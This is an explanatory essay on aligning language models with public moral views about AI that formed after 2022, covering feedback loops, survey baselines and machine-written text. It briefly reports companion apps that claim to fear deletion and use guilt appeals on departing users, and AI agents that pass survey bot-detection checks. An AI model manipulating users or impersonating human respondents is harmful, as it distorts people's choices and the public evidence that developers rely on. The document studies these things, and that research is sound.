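# Aligning AI models with public moral views about AI that formed after 2022

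## Why opinions about AI pose a special problem for alignment

AI alignment means making AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. Much of it concerns language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT. A developer must decide how its model will answer moral questions, and for most of them it can draw on a long written record of what people have thought. Moral questions about AI itself are harder because the public had barely discussed many of them before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. These questions include whether people should have AI companions, who is the author of an AI picture, whether AI systems have interests that people ought to respect (the question of machine welfare), what is wrong with a deepfake (a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of a real person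 doing or saying something they did not), and which work machines should take over. People now have views on these questions, but they formed them while AI systems were already writing text and talking to them.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to delete an AI companion, an AI system used for friendship, romance or emotional support. People do worry about this. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reprints a post from about 2022 by a user of the companion app Replika, who had read that deleting an account erases the companion with it. The user knew the companion was a program but still cared about it and wanted some way for it to go on alone. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) begins with a married parent who uninstalled a role-play app because it was taking up too much of their life, then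 grieved for a character they described as "just lines of code". For that study, a language model searched 307,717 posts on five Reddit forums and flagged 86,551 as possibly about the end of a relationship with a companion. That count is probably too high, because the researchers read 500 posts themselves and found that only 10% dealt with an ending, a rate that would give about 31,000 in total.

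The developer must decide how the model should answer. It could train the model to say that a companion is software and that deleting it wrongs nobody, or to say that nobody knows whether deleting it wrongs anyone. Users disagree about what they are deleting. Jaime Banks studied users of the companion app Soulmate when it shut down, and found that they described the event as deletion, departure or death. They coped differently depending on whether they saw the companion as a person, an idea, data, a platform or a mere function. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) summarises her study.

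Companies have already taken positions that bear on the answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a written document on how the company's models should act, calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool". Anthropic's equivalent for its model Claude, as Fortune (2026) reported, acknowledges uncertainty about whether Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*, Joanne Jang of OpenAI also distinguishes whether a model is conscious, which the company considers unanswerable for now, from how conscious it seems to users, which social scientists can study. *James Diacoumis's Shortform* welcomes a change to the Model Spec that has the model express uncertainty about its consciousness instead of denying that it is conscious. A user who asks about deleting a companion can therefore get a different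 answer after a company edits a document, even if neither the companion nor public opinion has changed.

### Where a model's answers come from

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. This makes the model likely to produce positions that are common in the collection. On AI companions, the collection might include forum posts, advertising copy and a lot of science fiction.

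The next stage of training uses human ratings, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and further training makes answers that the second model scores highly more likely. This brings the raters' opinions about AI into the training, even if nobody asked for those opinions.

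Companies also write behaviour specifications, which are documents that tell their models how to act. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes what Claude does. Such principles can also replace part of the raters' work. In the method that Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, a model uses them to generate the training feedback. OpenAI's specification, as *SpecEval* (2025) describes it, pairs detailed guidelines with examples of compliant and non-compliant answers. OpenAI trains models towards this document and tests them against it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company concedes that models often work where people don't agree on a single morally correct answer, and that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make. If that is right, people will still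 have to make the decision about the companion, even with a more capable model.

An alignment target is the set of views, values or rules that a developer trains a model to follow. Researchers use the idea loosely. Annotators for *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) read the abstracts of 281 papers on language technology from 2022 to 2025 and began with 25 labels for the papers' alignment targets. They also needed a label for abstracts that did not make the target clear. Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of targets: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can conflict in the deletion case, where a user may instruct the chatbot to help with uninstalling, prefer at that moment to keep the companion, and have an interest in spending the evenings with other people.

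Großmann describes three difficulties in aligning AI with what the public thinks is right: deciding that this should be the target, finding out what the public thinks, and dealing with a target that can move because of the system aimed at it. The third, which he calls performative target shift, matters most for opinions about AI. His example is that widespread interaction with AI systems may gradually make people more accepting of AI agency, so that a model's conduct changes the standard by which people later judge it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that has shaped what people want can score as well as one that respects their choices.

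### The appeal of older text, and its limits

An obvious remedy is to fix the target at a date before opinions began to shift. Text written before the end of 2022, when machine-written text was still rare, is already valued for a technical reason, since models can deteriorate when developers train them on other models' output. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* compares older data to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which manufacturers prize for its low radioactivity. Web data collected before 2022 is almost certainly human-written, but people collecting it now cannot rely even on date stamps to identify older text, because the stamps are easy to alter.

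There is also a moral argument for taking the public's values from a time before a chatbot could have changed them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers a person, Alice, whose preferences change under an AI system's influence until they reach a point that "initial Alice" would have found horrifying. It is then unclear which of her preferences should count. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that a system optimised for a person's current preferences may shift or manipulate them. Neither work proposes 2022 as a moral cut-off, but both describe the kind of influence that such a cut-off would be meant to avoid.

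This might work tolerably well for questions about honesty or cruelty, but it gives the developer very little guidance about the companion. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents an extreme case, a language model trained only on text from before 1931. Because that text predates chatbots, no chatbot could have influenced it, and it contains no opinions about them.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how much worse language models predict text written after their training data ends than text written before, in bits per byte (lower is better). A model with a 1913 cut-off scored 1.235 on earlier text and 1.604 on later text, which is 30% worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a 2023 cut-off, went from 0.855 to 1.214, or 42% worse. Predicting text differs from judging moral questions, and changes in style may explain some of the gap, but a model that predicts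 later writing badly is a poor guide to disputes that arose only in later writing.

Pre-2022 text contains some discussion of AI companions. Knox and colleagues draw on a 2010 story by Ted Chiang about people whose digital creatures lose the platform they live on, and mention the mourning ceremonies held in Japan after repair services ended for Sony's AIBO robot dogs. Scientific American describes a study of nearly 600 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 in which Replika users discussed mental health. Many praised the app, and several called their companion better than a real-world friend.

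Those posts create a further problem for the remedy. The people who wrote them had been talking to an AI companion, which several of them praised for listening without judging. On this question, an AI system had already had a chance to influence the people with the most first-hand experience to report before 2022, so even text written before ChatGPT may reflect AI influence.

A frozen target would also keep whatever mistakes people were making at the time. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues fear in *ProgressGym* that AI systems will reinforce a society's prevailing values and so perpetuate its moral errors. Training every future model on the opinions of 2022 would do this directly.

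### From model to public and back

If older text cannot supply the target, the developer has to ask people now. That leads into a circle:

1. A developer releases a model, and the model answers users' questions about AI, including whether deleting a companion is wrong.
2. People read the answers or discuss them with the model, and some of them form or change a view.
3. Researchers and companies collect people's views, through surveys, ratings of answers, and text from the web.
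4. The developer trains the next model on what they collected, and that model answers the next round of questions.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, identify double counting as the error that makes the circle harmful. Users treat the model as an independent third party, although it learned from people like them, and developers treat users' preferences as an independent source of truth, although the model has influenced them. Suppose a model tells its users for a year that deleting an AI wrongs nobody, and a survey then finds that 70% of them agree. Some of the 70% already thought so, but others are repeating the model's answer, so a developer who reads the whole figure as confirmation is counting that answer as evidence for itself. In the paper's formal model, enough mutual trust between people and AI leads a whole population to settle on a false belief.

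As evidence for the second step outside a formal model, Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models influenced people's opinions through writing assistance, search and conversation. They also found that the conceptual diversity of users' messages in real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models dropped suddenly after the release of new versions and stayed lower. In some cases, however, diversity rose over time. The drops fit the circle, but they do not show that anyone's moral views had changed.

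The fourth step has experimental support from a neighbouring subject, party politics. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans and the other from the reverse. They then asked both copies 160 survey questions that had not appeared in the training. Across three model families, the copies chose different answers to 12% to 41% of the questions, and in every run the differences went, on average, in the expected political direction. With one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the copies still differed on about 40% of questions in a subject that the researchers had removed entirely from the feedback. The effect carried over to new subjects much less reliably in the other two families.

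These are stress tests with a deliberately extreme 90/10 split. Some of the divergence may be random variation in training, and gentler training reduced it to between 3% and 4% in the two model families tested. The experiment also did not single out questions about AI. But if its result carries over to them, a developer could shift its model's answers on machine welfare without collecting any ratings on that subject, by drawing feedback from an unusual audience, such as people devoted to their AI companions.

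This kind of feedback loop can form around any topic. On most topics, older opinions and experience independent of AI provide a check on it. There is little older opinion about AI, and the system that helps form new opinions about it is itself an AI.

### Three channels of influence

AI influence here means any effect of AI systems on what people think. It reaches people through three channels, but only in two of them does a model's own output shape the opinions that models are then aligned with.

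Some of what people now read on the web is machine-written, meaning that a language model generated or substantially rewrote it. An article about AI companions may be machine-written, and the reader often cannot tell.

People also converse with AI systems, which can respond to their objections. A companion can even present itself as the party whose interests are in question. Knox and colleagues cite reports of companions that describe themselves as hurt by or afraid of deletion, and an analysis which found that popular companion apps often answer a user's goodbye with manipulative replies, including guilt appeals.

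People also experience AI's effects directly. An illustrator loses commissions to an image generator. A student finds a faked nude picture of herself circulating at school. Each may form a firm moral view as a result, and AI is plainly among its causes. People have always formed views about new technology this way. They judged factories after working in them and cars after living beside busy roads, and nobody discounts those judgements because factories and cars produced them.

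If the developer had trained its model to give the opposite answers and nothing else had changed, the illustrator would still be out of work and would probably think much the same about it. Someone whose view came from an article the model wrote, or from an evening's conversation with it, might now believe the reverse. A survey of such people therefore partly measures a choice the developer made in training, while a survey of illustrators adds information that the model did not supply.

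The distinction is harder to draw with AI companions, because talking to the companion is also the experience that the moral question concerns. A user who feels less lonely after months of talking to one has learned something about their own life. If the same user believes that the companion dreads deletion because it generated a sentence saying so, that sentence is their only evidence. Both beliefs came from the same conversations, so telling them apart requires asking the user for their reasons, not just recording their exposure (how much, and in what way, they have used or met AI systems).

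### The premise to be tested

Character.AI alone had 20 million monthly active users in 2025, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues report, and Knox and colleagues cite an estimate from the same year, by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. Use on that scale does not by itself show that all views on AI formed under AI influence, or that none of them can give a developer independent guidance. The plausibility of the first claim depends heavily on what counts as influence. If living alongside AI counts, the claim is close to true by definition for anyone who formed a view after 2022, including the illustrator, so little follows from it. If influence means that the output of models changed what people think, the claim has to be tested for particular people and particular questions. It could be true of views on machine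 welfare and false of views on automation. By the same estimate, nearly half of American teenagers do not use companions even a few times a month, and even a regular user may judge AI by convictions about work or the soul that are much older than any chatbot.

A developer that wants to align a model with such views has to find out which moral questions about AI are new, collect answers to them from people rather than machines, and measure how much AI has shaped those answers. It also has to check how its model already answers the questions. Then it must decide which views to count, work out how far older moral principles extend to the new questions, build the result into the model, and monitor whether the model's answers later reappear in public opinion.

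## Finding out which moral questions about AI are new

To tell how far AI has changed opinion on a question, a developer needs a baseline, meaning a measurement of opinion from before most people had used a chatbot. Baselines exist for some questions, such as those about robots and jobs, which pollsters asked years before the public had chatbots. For other questions, the earliest answers come from people who already lived with AI. Sorting the questions into these two groups mostly takes patient searching, and mistakes are easy to make because the vocabulary of AI has changed faster than the questions have.

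### A procedure for dating a question

1. Write the question as a full sentence that an ordinary person could answer. "AI companions" is a subject with several questions in it. Whether it is wrong to delete one and whether a lonely teenager should have one at all may have different histories.
2. Search dated text for the question, not only for its current name. Somebody writing about an AI companion in 1970 would have called it a computer or a program. Read a sample of what turns up, and note whether the writer was a user, a journalist, a philosopher or a novelist.
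3. Search older surveys for the same question or a close relative. Keep the exact wording, any explanation that came with it, and the dates of the fieldwork (the period in which people gave their answers).
4. Class the question. It was absent before 2022 if the searches turn up practically no public discussion. It was hypothetical if people discussed it but hardly anyone had to act on an answer. It was a matter of practice if people were already doing the thing and having to decide whether it was right.

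A developer can use a question's class to predict what older evidence exists. If the practice already existed, some people, perhaps only a few, had formed views from experience. If the question was hypothetical, the older evidence consists of arguments and perhaps survey answers about an imagined machine. Those answers are a weak baseline because people often change their minds when an imagined thing becomes real. If opinion on such a question changes after 2022, chatbots may have persuaded people, but people may also simply have encountered the technology for the first time.

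The cut-off is the start of 2022 rather than ChatGPT's release that November because two of the five issues changed sharply between those dates. Image generators reached the public that summer, and in June a Google engineer said that one of the company's language models was sentient.

### Searching dated text

In *Mapping AI Ethics Narratives*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 539,743 English-language tweets from 2015 to 2022 and used language models to help sort them by topic. Discussion grew from 2017 and peaked in early 2020, so Twitter users were arguing about AI ethics well before ChatGPT. But more than 90% of the tweets fell under one heading, "Legal & Ethical", which is too broad to show whether anyone had asked about AI companions. "Business & Economics", where one might look for arguments about jobs, was the smallest of the seven headings.

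The researchers found the tweets through hashtags such as "Ethical AI", and they acknowledge that this misses posts without the tag. They therefore collected posts by people who already thought of their subject as AI ethics. A warehouse worker complaining about robots or a Replika user describing a friendship had no reason to add the hashtag, so the tweets don't show that people had little to say about machines and jobs.

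Counting posts over time can make an old question look new. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from that Reddit forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about using it for mental health support, began rising steadily almost immediately after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Dating the companionship question from that rise would place it in 2024, about seven years after Replika users began posting about their own attachments. The rise reflects a change in what the users of one product thought worth posting. Posts about programming became rarer over the same period, possibly because that use had become routine. A search should therefore record both the earliest clear statement of a question and the point at which discussion took off.

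News coverage of AI changed around ChatGPT's release. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) gathered 5,846 articles mentioning AI, published by 18 heavily visited English-language news sites in the six months before the release and the six months after. The monthly number of articles rose from 132 to 842. Software labelled the 49,120 sentences about AI by the kinds of situation they describe, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

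Two people read 400 sentences that already carried such a label, half from each period, and judged what part AI played in them. One reader found AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Part of this rise came from talk of threats with no particular harm attached, which roughly doubled. The rise applies only to sentences that already contained the language of danger, and the change in AI news as a whole was much smaller.

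The details of the coverage are more useful than the headline figure for working out when a moral question arose. Deepfakes were a concern throughout the twelve months. References to pictures and other artworks made up a smaller share of the coverage after the release than before it, and Ryazanov and colleagues think this may be because image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney were already in the news. The later coverage was more varied partly because of the harms it reported, including harm to chatbot users' mental health. The coverage doesn't measure what readers thought, although it was probably one way people who had never used AI learned about it.

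### Essays from before and after ChatGPT

Anyone searching old text for a moral question also has to recognise it when the words for it have changed. Short essays from the University of Helsinki's free online course on the ethics of AI show how hard this can be. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 56,878 English essays that 3,582 students wrote for the course between November 2020 and October 2024. The set questions stayed the same throughout, so students answered the same prompts about AI ethics before and after ChatGPT.

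The researchers compared the 21,869 essays from before the release with the 22,227 from at least a year after it, excluding the 12,782 in between. Mean essay length rose from 150.5 to 230.1 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks), with a jump around March 2023. Students wrote more sentences per essay, but the sentences were hardly longer. Words that language models use unusually often became far more common. The rate of "delve" rose 10.45-fold, "foster" 10.84-fold and "crucial" 7.61-fold. The vocabulary within each essay became less varied, partly because longer texts repeat more words.

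Leppänen and colleagues cannot show that any particular essay is machine-written. But they see the data, especially the essay lengths, as a strong sign that a meaningful proportion of students had begun to submit essays written at least partly by a language model.

The words for ethical problems moved too, and not all in the same direction:

| Term | Later rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
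|---|---|
| Deep fake | 0.27 |
| Fake news | 0.38 |
| Misinformation | 2.66 |
| Copyright | 1.05 |
| Intellectual property | 3.44 |
| Accountability | 3.04 |
| Transparency | 4.35 |

But the researchers found no meaningful change in the broad themes. They ran topic models, which group texts by the words that tend to occur together, on the two assignments that gave students the most freedom to choose their subject.

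The term "deep fake" became less common in students' essays just as the tools for making faked videos were spreading. Its rate fell from 28 to about 8 uses per million tokens, or from roughly 90 mentions in the earlier essays to 40 in the later ones. It is more likely that the students, or their chatbots, had started calling the problem "misinformation" than that students had lost interest in it, so dating their concern by the term "deep fake" would probably be misleading. This is partly a guess, because the term was rare to begin with. "Misinformation" is also an imperfect replacement. It suits a forged speech by a president better than a faked nude picture of a classmate, which does harm even when everyone knows it is fake.

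The essays are much better evidence of students' wording than of their views. A topic model can group two essays under bias even if one student wants a ban and the other sees no problem. The researchers also caution that stable themes are to be expected when the essay questions don't change. If language models wrote part of the later essays, some of the new emphasis comes from the models, and the data can't be used to separate it from the students' own. So the study cannot establish whether students' moral views changed. That would require reading what the essays recommend and knowing who wrote the later ones. The 21,869 earlier essays are more valuable for working out when a question first arose, since they record what students chose to raise before ChatGPT could have written any of it.

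### Searching older surveys

Surveys avoid some of these problems because pollsters ask a known group of people fixed questions. The best-timed survey is *How do people feel about AI?*, by two British research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute. They surveyed 4,010 adults in Great Britain in November and December 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the fieldwork began, so some answers probably came in after the release, but before the surge of public interest that followed.

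The institutes asked about 17 uses of AI, from unlocking a phone by facial recognition to autonomous weapons. They did not ask about AI companions, AI art, deepfakes or machine welfare. Earlier surveys would not have filled the gap. According to Modhvadia's slides, also titled *How do people feel about AI?*, they typically covered AI in general, self-driving cars, facial recognition and automation. The omissions reflect what the two institutes considered pressing. They chose uses based on emerging policy priorities and growing use in public life, and neither criterion would have led them to the conversations Replika users were having at home.

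If earlier surveys didn't ask a question, their results on a similar one can still help. When the institutes asked about robotic care assistants, 78% of people worried that patients would miss out on human contact, and 46% worried about job cuts. The fear that machines will replace human company was therefore common before most people had a chatbot that could have prompted it.

A second wave surveyed 3,513 adults across the UK in October and November 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that 40% of the public had by then used a general-purpose language model. When asked about care robots, 82% worried about lost human contact and 53% about job cuts. Mental health chatbots were new to the questionnaire; 68% worried that they would reduce human contact, and only 36% considered them beneficial. Concern was higher than in the first wave for all six uses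 that the two waves shared, while opinions of the benefits stayed mostly level. Concern rose especially sharply for AI that assesses claims for welfare benefits, from 44% to 59%. Only 18% of people had heard of that use, so the rise may reflect a general change of mood about AI more than experience of the system.

The Ada Lovelace Institute calls such comparisons indicative rather than conclusive. The two waves had different respondents. The second also covered Northern Ireland and deliberately included more people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, with the results then weighted to match the population.

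The two waves also show how an old word can take on a new meaning. In 2022 the questionnaire defined AI as computers performing complex tasks "commonly thought to require intelligence". Two years later the definition added that these systems can generate text, images, music or videos. Such a shift causes little trouble for questions about a specific use, such as care robots, but a lot for questions about AI in general. Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans in 2018 whether they supported or opposed AI, and two Australian surveys later reused the question, as *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services* describes. If a pollster asked it again today in the same words, many respondents would think of ChatGPT. The word "chatbot" has changed too, since in 2018 it usually meant a scripted chat box on a company's website.

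### The history of the five issues

The automation of work has the longest record. English textile workers were breaking machines in the 1810s, and John Maynard Keynes wrote about "technological unemployment" in 1930. In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can hand to machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper, and 58% said yes while 41% said no. Ryazanov and colleagues note that research on older news coverage repeatedly found job displacement among the dangers journalists linked to AI. People were losing work to machines throughout this time, so the general question had already come up in practice, and polls had measured opinion on it. Whether machines should do the work of illustrators and writers is a newer version of the question, and the older polls give only indirect guidance on it.

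The word "deepfake" dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos edited to show the faces of famous actresses. Reddit closed the forum for these videos in early 2018, and by the end of 2019 California, Texas and Virginia had passed laws against some kinds of deepfake. The practice therefore had victims, critics and laws against it well before ChatGPT.

People have doctored photographs to deceive or humiliate since the nineteenth century, so the moral question about deepfakes is older than the word. In 2019 Pew asked Americans about altered videos and images meant to mislead, and 77% wanted restrictions on them. A search of questionnaires for the word "deepfake" would miss that question. More people have encountered the problem since then, and in the British survey of 2024, 58% reported having come across deepfakes.

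Questions about AI art have a shorter history. In October 2018 Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500. The Paris collective Obvious had produced the portrait with a program that learned from thousands of older paintings, and signed it with a line of the program's mathematics. People argued over who deserved credit, because the collective had drawn on code that the artist Robbie Barrat had shared online. People in the art world already had to decide whether the author was the collective, the programmer or the machine.

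A few years after the sale, but before ChatGPT's release, researchers in Japan led by Hiromi Yokoyama surveyed the public about four uses of AI, namely art, customer service, weapons and crime prediction. *Octagon measurement*, with Yuko Ikkatai as first author, reports the survey, and the University of Tokyo's *Measuring trust in AI* (2022) describes it. Respondents judged each use on eight themes, including privacy, accountability and human control, and were far more sceptical of weapons than of the other three uses. Authorship was not one of the themes, so the survey provides a baseline for general unease about AI art but not for views on who made the picture.

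Tilman Hartwig, one of the researchers, said many topics had needed more explanation than the team expected, and the abstract in The Living Library's *Octagon measurement* repeats the warning about the eight themes. Some respondents may have formed their view while answering. The team then surveyed about 1,000 people each in Japan, the United States and Germany and published the results in September 2022, according to the University of Tokyo's *Researchers develop a new way to see how people feel*. Lab Manager's *A New Way to See How People Feel about Artificial Intelligence* reports that this survey opened with AI-generated singers, a topic that is again close to the question of authorship but not the same.

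There is also almost no earlier record of people asking whether a company may train an AI image generator on living artists' work without their permission. A few lawyers had written about the question, but it became a public dispute only in the second half of 2022, when anyone could type an illustrator's name into a generator and get an imitation of their style.

The moral question about AI companionship is older than the term "AI companion". In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. This troubled him, as did psychiatrists who hoped to automate therapy. He argued that computers ought not to do some things even if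 they can. A search for "AI companion" would not find the book, though it deals with recognisably the same question.

From 2017, Replika made the question part of daily life for a minority, as its users' Reddit posts show. The wider public had views on related matters. In a 2012 Eurobarometer survey, 60% of people in the European Union wanted to ban robots from the care of children, the elderly and the disabled. After 2022, more people had their own experience of AI. According to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research, the public is now knowingly using AI tools at scale for the first time.

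Philosophers took up machine welfare early. Hilary Putnam's paper *Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?* (1964) asked whether a robot with the same psychology as a person would be conscious. He concluded that answering this requires a decision more than a discovery, and he expected the civil rights of robots to become a real problem sooner than people thought. The wider public encountered the question about an actual system in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the *Washington Post* that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. The AIMS survey had already asked Americans about the moral standing of AI in 2021, when most could only imagine such machines. Almost no one had to act on an answer, apart from the few who hesitated before deleting an AI companion, so the question belongs among the hypothetical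 ones.

Fiction can badly mislead this kind of search. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a visitor comes to a robot factory for a league that wants to free the robots. A text search might count her lines as early public support for robot rights. But she is a fictional character, and the robots go on to kill almost everyone, so audiences may well have left opposed to robot rights. The play shows that someone could pose the question in 1920, but finding out what people thought about it would take letters, reviews or surveys. Training a language model doesn't separate characters' speeches from people's opinions, which is one reason for caution with models trained only on old text.

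By this procedure none of the five issues was wholly new in 2022, although one of the narrower questions within them was. The verdicts differ more in how many people had faced each question, and in whether anyone had asked the public about it:

| Issue | Question | Earliest evidence | Verdict | Older opinion for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of work | May employers replace people with machines? | Machine-breaking in the 1810s | Matter of practice | National polls, such as Pew's of 2017 |
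| Deepfakes | Is it wrong to fake a sexual video of a real person? | Reddit, 2017 | Matter of practice | Pew's 2019 question on altered videos, which concerned deception |
| AI art and authorship | Who is the author of an AI picture? | Christie's sale, 2018 | Matter of practice for a small circle | Japanese survey on AI art, without a theme for authorship |
| AI art and authorship | May a company train on artists' work without asking? | Public image generators, 2022 | Absent before 2022 | General views on copying and consent |
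| AI companionship | Should people turn to a machine for company? | ELIZA, 1966; Replika, 2017 | Matter of practice for a minority | Surveys on care robots; posts by Replika users |
| AI companionship | Is it wrong to delete a companion? | Mourning for AIBO robot dogs; a Replika user's post from about 2022 | Matter of practice for a few | Accounts by owners and users |
| Machine welfare | Can an AI system be wronged? | Putnam, 1964 | Hypothetical | Philosophers' arguments; a survey from 2021 |

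## Collecting human answers and keeping machine answers out

Older text and surveys provide no usable baseline for many questions about AI, so developers have to find out what people think now. They can collect writing from the web, question an online panel, survey a random sample of the population, or interview people at length. Machine-written text can get into all of these, and a developer that mistakes it for public opinion commits a direct form of the double counting that Qiu and colleagues warn about.

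The risk varies a lot between sources. In the table, an opt-in panel is a pool of people who sign up to take surveys, usually for small payments. An AI agent is a system that can carry out a task on a computer, such as completing a web form, without a person guiding each step.

| Source of views | How machine-written text gets in | How easily |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the web | Anyone can publish it, and readers often cannot tell | Very easily |
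| Survey with an openly shared link | One person can submit thousands of answers | Very easily |
| Opt-in panel | Members paste from a chatbot or send an agent | Depends on the platform |
| Random sample of home addresses | An invited person can still use a chatbot | Only on a small scale |
| Interview in person | Someone would have to recite a machine's words | Hardly at all |
| Interview by an AI | The machine writes the questions | Always, though on the asking side |

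### Text from the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

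The researchers also ranked websites by how many well-connected sites link to them. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, which include Harvard's and the European Union's, and 27.5% on the least central, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and private individuals. It was 32.8% for pages in English only, 17.0% for pages with no English, and about 6% for addresses ending in .edu or .gov.

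A developer could avoid much machine-written text by using only text from universities and governments, but it would then be collecting the views of institutions. Members of the public are more likely to write on the sites where the share of machine-written text is highest.

They also write on social media, where the 24% doesn't apply. The study covers only pages that a crawler can reach and that have at least 500 characters of main text. This excludes many of the big social platforms and most single posts and comments. Much of what users of AI companions write about deletion is in such posts.

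The figure also doesn't show whose opinion a page expresses. It counts both pages whose writers worked out their own argument and had a chatbot tidy the prose, and pages that a company generated to attract visitors. The first kind is much less of a problem for a study of moral views.

An AI search tool that summarises opinion from the web could retrieve machine-written answers and lose minority views, which a study of public opinion needs to capture. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated what happens when a language model's answers become web articles that the same model later retrieves. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. Both researchers work for a marketing firm, and many of their questions were requests for recommendations, such as the best people to watch on a streaming site, so the results may be different for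 moral questions.

### Correcting for detector error

Software that detects machine-written text makes two kinds of mistake, so the share of pages it flags is not the share that a machine wrote. Its sensitivity is the proportion of machine-written pages that it flags. Its specificity is the proportion of human-written pages that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged pages are a mixture of correct and mistaken flags:

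flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of pages. The true share of machine-written pages is then 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9%. Out of 1,000 pages, roughly 93 are machine-written, and the detector flags 75 of those. It also flags 45 of the 907 that people wrote. This correction gives a good estimate of the total, but it can't identify which pages were misclassified. If the developer deletes every flagged page, it loses 45 human pages and keeps about 19 machine-written ones.

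The result depends heavily on the error rates. With a specificity of 0.90 instead of 0.95, the same 12% would imply a true share of only 3%. Visokay and colleagues therefore measured specificity by running their detectors on web pages from before 2022, when hardly any text was machine-written, and counting every flag as a mistake. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They had set it to a false-positive rate of 1% on standard test texts, so a developer that relied on that figure would have badly overestimated the machine-written share. As a check, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

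Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has labelled the machine-written pages on the web, so the researchers used collections of text known to come from language models. For text in other languages, the main detector's sensitivity was 0.363, which would mean that the 12% in the example implies a true share of about 22%. A statistical model combined the detectors' results, with error rates that varied by language and, for false alarms, by page length and type of site. It estimates a share of 22.9% to 24.4% for August 2026.

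That range probably understates the total uncertainty. The test collections contain text from models of 2023 to 2025, and if newer models are harder to detect, the true share of machine-written text is higher than estimated. The statistical model allows for some change in the detector's sensitivity, but it can't easily distinguish a decline in sensitivity from a decline in machine-written text on the web. A developer that gathers pages on one subject can at least repeat the test for false alarms by running its detector on pages about that subject from before 2022.

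### Machine-made survey answers

Machines can also answer surveys, even though surveys put questions to particular people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI system that answers surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions commonly used to catch bots and careless respondents. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

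Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, accept that the threat deserves study but think Westwood overstated it. They distinguish people who get a chatbot's help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain a false identity in a panel without human involvement. Westwood demonstrated the second. An agent in a real panel would also need a credible account history and would have to pass checks on its device and its past answers. One of the five researchers works for the panel company Prolific, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their distinction is still sound, but finding out whether such agents are common requires measurement.

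*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of the real people failed them. Five worked well, including a check for typing that was too fast or too regular to be human. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms and counted the respondents who failed at least one of the five tests. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 41% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), and between 8.6% and 19.6% on the other five platforms. Among the people tested in person, it was 2.4%.

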